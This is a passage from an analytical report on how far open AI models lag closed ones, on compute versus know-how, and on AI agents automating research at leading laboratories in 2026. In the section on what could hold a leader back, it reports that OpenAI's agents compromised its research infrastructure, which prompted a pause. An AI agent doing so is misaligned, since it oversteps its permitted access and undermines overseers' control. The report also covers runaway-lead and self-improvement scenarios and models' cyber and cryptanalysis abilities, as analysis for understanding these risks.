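| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Tests of AI agents, from November 2025 | 4.8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

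The estimated lag depends on how closely an open model must match a closed one to count as having caught up. For its May estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its test results and recalculated the index for each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gave a lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag was six months.

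A rough check supports the longer figure. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a little over a point a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to six or seven months of progress.

Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The two estimates used different methods, and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval. The lag has also varied widely around its average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap.

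A follower's lag in months can also shrink while its capability gap in points stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. If a follower had stayed 8 points behind throughout, its lag in months would have fallen by almost half.

Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers train on tasks that resemble the public ones. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), these developers get such tasks by buying training environments, which are sets of practice tasks that a program can check. The leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. These purchases spread know-how, as distillation does, and work best for skills that tests already measure. Lambert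 expects open models to have more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where much of the useful data is private.

The lag of 8–10 months measured on private tests may be somewhat too high, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. A few closed laboratories have also had access to parts of the "private" tests, which would have helped their models pass each threshold earlier.

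Cloutier and colleagues report that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the agent era. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 marks the start of the era instead, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving. With only three eras, the choice of one starting model can change the trend.

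Followers matched o1's central skill before its other abilities. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 in mathematics after four months but was still 12 points behind on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, which is why the lag for o1 is 8.5 months.

### Cyber skills as a test case

Governments have carefully measured the lag in cyber skills, because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same capabilities. On AISI's short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, although AISI gives the network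 results less weight because it has few networks. By AISI's tests, the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025.

Lyptus Research found a similar lag of about 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

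The results for its successor, GLM-5.3, show that a single test can mislead. In August Z.ai reported that the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of how well models build attacks. Two months later Epoch AI placed it 6–7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber index. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on its test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

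Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable 5 and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

### The bias from unreleased models

All these estimates count from one release date to another, but a laboratory has a capability as soon as it finishes training the model. The lag in development is

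*measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release*

OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate the delay for Fable 5 at about 114 days (3.7 months), assuming Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If the delay for GPT-5.4 was the same, and Z.ai took one month to release GLM-5.2, which is only a guess, the lag of 3.4 months would become 3.4 + 3.7 − 1, or about six months.

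Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new and so can't explain why open models seem to be catching up faster. That is a fair point about the trend, but the measured lag is still an underestimate.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. An index can include a model only if outsiders have enough test results for it, and Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Followers may hold models back too. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. But a follower that hopes to win users by publishing its weights has less reason to wait, so leaving out unreleased models probably makes the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is.

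### The gap between the leading laboratories

The split between open and closed models does not match the split between leaders and followers. The table lists the highest-scoring model from each of nine developers on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | April 23 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | June 9 | 161.0 |
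| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | February 19 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | April 8 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | May 19 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Open | June 16 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 20 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | April 24 | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | Closed | April 17 | 148.9 |

That summer, the lag between open and closed models mostly reflected the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic had over everyone else. The two were effectively tied, since the uncertainty in each score is many times the 0.3 points between them. Google was 6 points behind them but only about 2 ahead of the best open model. xAI, a closed American laboratory with a lot of compute, trailed three Chinese companies that gave their models away.

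Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has held the top place for long. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads are shorter partly because releases are more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. The leads are measured for single models, so a company that replaced its own best model would have led for longer than these figures show.

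The leading laboratories were still releasing new models in November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second on its index at the time. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the same week, a small improvement on an earlier Gemini 4 model.

### Separating compute from "secret sauce"

A laboratory can lead because it has more compute or because it knows something that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected the compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

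*ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε*

*y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, or log-odds. Training compute is *c*, and *δ* is the advantage of models from a later period over earlier ones with the same compute, which represents progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce", *ν*, is whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than others with the same compute. It can include private data, fine-tuning methods, good engineering or a strong teacher model. *ε* is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

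The shared progress comes out as a 7.5-fold gain in compute. The conversion takes four steps:

1. The estimate of *β* is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
2. Models from July 2024 to March 2025 had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from October 2022 to September 2023 with the same compute and the same kind of developer.
3. The extra compute that would have had the same effect is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times.
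4. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.692 gives 1/(1 + e^−0.692), or about 67%.

The methods and data that everyone had adopted in about a year and a half would raise a model's score from 50% to 67%, and ten times the compute would raise it from 50% to 69%. The same methods and data would raise a score of 90% to only about 95%.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure is based on two models, the highest scorers in the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77% of the score for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and across the 122 from ten major developers it explains 45%. Company effects explain 14–18%.

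Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while compute rose about 5,000-fold. The regression divides the rise in score as follows.

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

By this account, compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for a model of its size. But the −1.3 could also arise because compute helps less at the top than the equation assumes, as Mertens and colleagues' results for smaller samples suggest. The last column of the next table applies their conversion to each sample.

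| Sample | Models | Log-odds added by ten times the compute | Shared gain by 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.096 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 0.467 | 51-fold |

Among the 61 models with the most compute, the coefficient on compute is 0.467, a little more than half the 0.789 in the full sample, and the shared gain is about seven times larger. With the lower coefficient, the 5,000-fold growth in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or about two thirds. Compute would still be the largest cause, but no longer almost the only one. These subsamples are small, and the 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are statistically indistinguishable from no gain, so the 7.5 is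 best taken as a rough average over very different models.

The 80–90% figure also applies to the frontier's rise over two years, whereas the question of monopoly is about why one laboratory was ahead of another at a given time. The company effects are more relevant to that question, but they are imprecise for the laboratories that matter most. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to having about ten times the compute of a small developer, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek and 61 times for Microsoft. The standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as the estimate, though, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

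The effect of know-how is much clearer below the frontier. In January 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on the test was Google's Flan-UL2. A later NVIDIA model did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to the saving. Some of what looks like know-how is compute that someone else used, because a small model trained on a large model's answers looks efficient only if the large model's compute isn't counted. Efficiency also varies a great deal within each company. Even after allowing for the developer and the date, a model near the top of the range uses its compute about 41 times as effectively as one near the bottom, so companies evidently can't produce their best results at will.

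### What the 809 models leave out

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their sample, dropping ten, including o1, because their data do not cover the compute a model uses while it answers. When they put the ten back, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The omission matters a lot because the study's data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common, and all the leading laboratories have since adopted reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, gained most of its skill at competition mathematics from reinforcement learning, which used far less compute than training its base model. The new method improved the model far more than that amount of compute would otherwise have done.

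Compute for the closed models is uncertain too. Their developers don't publish it, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed amount, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, and compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

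MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, and other skills may depend on compute differently. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for about three quarters of the best models' scores, and the shared gain was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

The equation also gives a new method the same multiplier at every scale, a problem that better data wouldn't fix. If the benefit of a method grows with compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the Transformer, the regression will attribute some of that benefit to compute. A lead then can't be split into separate shares for compute and know-how, because each is worth more to a laboratory that has the other.

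Even so, the results fit what followers have done since. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months after Grok 4, scored higher with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Matching an old level now takes much less compute, but the laboratories that reach a new level first have mostly been those with the most compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

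### Whether cheaper models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even if leaders keep spending more, their performance lead over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget, will eventually shrink. This is because a fixed budget buys more effective compute every year as chips and methods improve, and each further increase in compute improves a model less.

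Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate the argument as a formula for the gap in loss after *t* years:

*gap = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α*

Each year, effective compute grows by a factor of *g_a* from better methods and data and by a factor of *g_h* from better hardware. The leader's budget also grows by a factor of *g_i*. *C₀* is the effective compute that the leader and follower both start with, and *A* and *α* come from a scaling law. In this invented example, methods and hardware together multiply effective compute by 4 a year, the leader triples its budget every year, *α* is 0.1, and both start with an avoidable loss of 1. The second row assumes that secrecy limits the follower's yearly gain to a factor of 2.

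| Gap in loss after | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the methods | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| The leader keeps some methods secret | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

In the first row the gap widens for about five years before it starts to close. A widening gap today is therefore not evidence against the argument, which makes the argument hard to test. Secrecy roughly doubles the largest gap, and after 20 years the follower is still further behind than it ever was in the first row. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume shared methods for simplicity, and point out that followers still converge in the long run if some progress reaches them. That may be too late to matter to a company or a government.

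The assumption about budgets is just as strong. A leader that tripled its spending every year for 20 years would end up spending 3.5 billion times its starting budget. It would have to slow down long before then, and followers would catch up sooner. Real followers also increase their spending. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek roughly tripled its training compute between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026. The gap on Epoch AI's index has held steady at 7 or 8 points while both leaders and followers have been spending more.

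Whether the gap closes also depends on how it is measured. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the leader and follower eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit. An exam score, for example, can't exceed 100%, so the follower must eventually come close to the leader. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute, and few useful measures grow that slowly.

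A follower can look close to the leader on one kind of measure and far behind on the other. Suppose a long task consists of many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a user wants it to succeed half the time. If a model makes a mistake in a fraction *ε* of steps, the longest such task it can do has about 0.69/*ε* steps. A follower with an error rate of 1% can manage about 69 steps, and a leader with 0.1% can manage about 690, even though their success rates on single steps are 99% and 99.9%. Epoch AI's index has no upper limit and seems to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so on that scale a follower with a fixed budget would keep falling further behind even while its exam scores converged with the leader's.

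The right measure depends on the use. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger chess program. Some dangerous abilities may be similar, because a model that can guide an amateur through a cyberattack does most of the harm even if it isn't the best. The leader's advantage could last in long software projects, where the length of the job matters. Some rewards also go only to the leader, however small its margin, as when a government gives its whole contract to the model with the highest score.

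## Unreleased models and automated research in 2026

All the estimates of how far followers lag measure the time between public releases. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had unreleased models, and their researchers were handing a growing share of their work to AI agents. Followers have usually caught up within months, but that could change if a company uses a private model, unavailable to anyone else, to help build its next one. Research at both companies seems to have sped up, but by the end of the year there was little sign that either was pulling ahead of the other.

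### What laboratories hold back

Companies keep every leading model private for months while they test and refine it, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to withhold that model for months.

A company can also release a model but restrict part of what it can do. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Tests of the public version could therefore understate the capabilities OpenAI had.

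Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff and outside researchers were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company committed in its reply to withholding its best models permanently.

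Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold these models. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell it to competitors. Keeping the model secret would also deprive rivals of the kind of hint they got from GPT-3 and o1.

### How much research AI does at OpenAI

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

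Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. These figures measure usage, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

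OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at tasks from its researchers' real work. It used an AI classifier to judge the tasks, grouped them by how long a person would probably need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over the six months to July, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18. The table gives its estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

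| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, although some of its researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. In the September figures, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

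A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that research takes 46% less time. Somebody has to find out which attempts failed, and the work that agents can't do still takes as long as before. If agents take over a fraction *f* of a project's time and do that part *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

*1 / (1 − f + f/s)*

Suppose coding and analysis take four weeks of a ten-week project, and waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next take the other six. Agents that do the coding and analysis ten times as fast would make the whole project 1.56 times as fast. Even if they did that work instantly, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

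### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

METR, the evaluation organisation, tried to measure at Anthropic whether models are improving faster, which success on single tasks can't show. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results.

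METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

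Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. But METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

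The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this could be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR couldn't settle the question by testing everything itself, because it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

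Readers can't check much of this either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors speed up their own work. If that is accurate, Anthropic knows things about training or using models that would help its competitors. But this is Anthropic's own judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether the information would save a competitor a week or a year.

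In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The closest comparable figures for Google come from the documentation of one of its Gemini 4 models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares Google's and OpenAI's internal data with a forecast based on METR's tests. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that agents complete 80% of the time. The forecast for September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The companies may have counted tasks somewhat differently, but neither company's agents look far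 ahead of the other's in daily work.

Naam concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than the forecasts imply. But the 80% threshold is demanding, and Naam lists the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Such an assistant is unreliable, but it can save a lot of time when failed attempts waste little effort and are easy to recognise.

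Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the opposite conclusion from METR's work. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. One year of data from one company is weak evidence for that forecast, especially when the estimate could be as low as 1.1. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, but it doesn't refute METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster.

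### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Long before any AI could do research, people argued about whether self-improvement would favour a single project. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias from late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011.

Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own program would become better at improving it, so the gains would compound. One system might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He gave two main reasons why the gains would stay inside that project. First, AI projects in 2008 used completely different designs, so an improvement to one program would be useless in another. Even two AIs of the same design would represent what they knew differently if they had learned separately. Second, he thought better algorithms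 mattered much more than more hardware, and a project that needed only algorithms would not have to take months to buy or build computers.

Hanson also expected rapid growth once machines could think, but he expected it to be spread across many AIs, their owners and the economy around them. He thought most technologies start with many incompatible designs and then settle on a standard one, after which developers can easily trade parts and copy one another's improvements. He also thought accumulated knowledge mattered more than clever architecture, and that no single project was likely to gather most of the world's knowledge.

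Later assessments disagree about who predicted better. In one that went through the predictions individually, Hanson came out slightly ahead, though by its account other weightings could produce a draw or a clear win for him. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand that Hanson considered promising. He also expected AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. But Hanson was right that designs would converge, since most of the field now uses neural networks, often of the same kind, the Transformer. Hardware also turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky had expected.

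Some readers object to that verdict because developers still train most models from scratch and two language models can't simply pool what they have learned. Averaging the weights of two models can combine their skills, but generally only if they began from the same trained model. Others defend Yudkowsky on algorithms by imagining that someone had sent the Transformer paper back to 2008. They argue that researchers might have got a long way with the computers of the time, or built better ones once they knew what to run on them. But Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the Transformer's advantage over older networks is small when compute is scarce, which counts against that argument.

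On the spread of methods, the record since 2014 favours Hanson. Other laboratories could use GANs, the Transformer and BERT almost as soon as they read about them. Companies have since stopped publishing many of their improvements, which rivals could otherwise use. Neither argument depended on this obstacle. The debate's central question remains open, because until recently people did nearly all the research. A doubling of pace over a year is dramatic by the standards of most industries, but far slower than a leap that takes weeks or hours.

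### A constant lag at a faster pace

A leader can pull ahead in capability even if followers keep copying it as quickly as ever. The gap between them is

*gap in points = points gained per month × lag in months*

If the frontier rises by 2 points a month on a capability index, a follower four months behind trails by 8 points. If the pace doubles to 4 points a month, the same lag leaves the follower 16 points behind. The follower would have to cut its lag to two months to keep the gap at 8 points.

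The difference has a large effect on test scores. If the leader scores 50% on a test with the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses and an invented steepness of 0.2, a follower 8 points behind scores 17%, and one 16 points behind scores 4%.

However, the leader gains no extra time. If it paused development to make a system safe, the follower would still reach its level four months later, so the pressure to race that Bostrom described would be as strong as before.

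A runaway lead requires the lag itself to grow. In the table, the leader starts at 160 points and speeds up from 2 points a month to 4. One follower does the same four months later, and the other never speeds up.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower that speeds up later | Follower that never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 152 (8 behind) | 152 (8 behind) |
| 4 | 176 | 160 (16 behind) | 160 (16 behind) |
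| 8 | 192 | 176 (16 behind) | 168 (24 behind) |
| 12 | 208 | 192 (16 behind) | 176 (32 behind) |

After a year, the slower follower is eight months behind instead of four. But the two followers have identical scores for the first four months, so anyone watching a leader accelerate has to wait at least that long to learn whether its lead is growing. The wait is longer if the leader doesn't release its new models.

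Released models showed no sign of one laboratory pulling ahead of the others in the first half of 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, yet OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's the following summer. The gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index also hardly changed between October 2025 and May 2026. These results are reassuring about the period before agents did much research on their own, but they are weaker evidence about the months since, when OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff.

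### What could hold a leader back

Agents can write code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but running the experiments still takes chips. OpenAI calls compute a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Experiments per researcher there reached a record in August 2026, although researchers also had much more compute than the year before. Running small trials only partly avoids this limit, because some methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale.

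Scarce compute slows the leading laboratory but doesn't close its lead. A laboratory with more chips can run more agents and test more of their ideas, so automation may make its hardware advantage more valuable. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That weakens the case for an early slowdown, though readers can't see most of the evidence.

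Safety problems can also delay a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. But pausing one model doesn't necessarily stop the rest of the laboratory. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, Astra's share of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

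OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use their own research agents, and smaller developers can buy access to the public versions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. As long as the leading companies sell their models, each advance also speeds up their competitors. If a company kept its best model for internal use, its rivals would be working with older tools, and its advantage would depend on how much better the new model was at research.

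Methods can also spread through leaks. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A stolen model that could do research would be worth more than a stolen method, because a thief with enough chips could also use the model as a researcher.

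Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. A competitor can't hire away an AI agent, and the agent's owner can record everything it does and erase what it has learned. If a few people directing thousands of agents could do the work of a large department, far fewer employees would know the whole method, so less know-how would spread when people changed jobs.

The need for money gives companies a reason to release their best models. Training runs and data centres are expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent the autumn courting investors, who want growing sales. A company can earn money from older models while it uses its best one internally, but only until a competitor offers something better. With a four-month lead, it could hold back each new model for nearly four months and still have the best product on the market. After that, it would have to release the model or start losing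 customers. Government funding or a very profitable internal use of the model could remove this pressure, and then outsiders might not learn of a large lead until long after it began.

### Separate discoveries in cryptography

Outsiders rarely get to compare two companies' unreleased models, but a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on December 5, 2026, allowed a partial comparison. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

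Anthropic had published similar findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses reported in December were in cryptography that people rely on, and both companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

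The joint statement is good evidence of parallel progress. Two laboratories had models that could help find serious flaws in widely used cryptography, so any lead one had didn't stop the other from reaching the same ability. The statement doesn't show that they used the same methods or even found the same weaknesses. Both were deliberately testing their models on cryptography, which makes similar discoveries more likely. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether one company was days or months ahead.

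The companies' plans suggest that they expect other laboratories to find the same flaws before long. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are hurrying partly because someone could steal the findings, but they would have had less reason to rush if they had expected other laboratories to need many years to find the flaws themselves.
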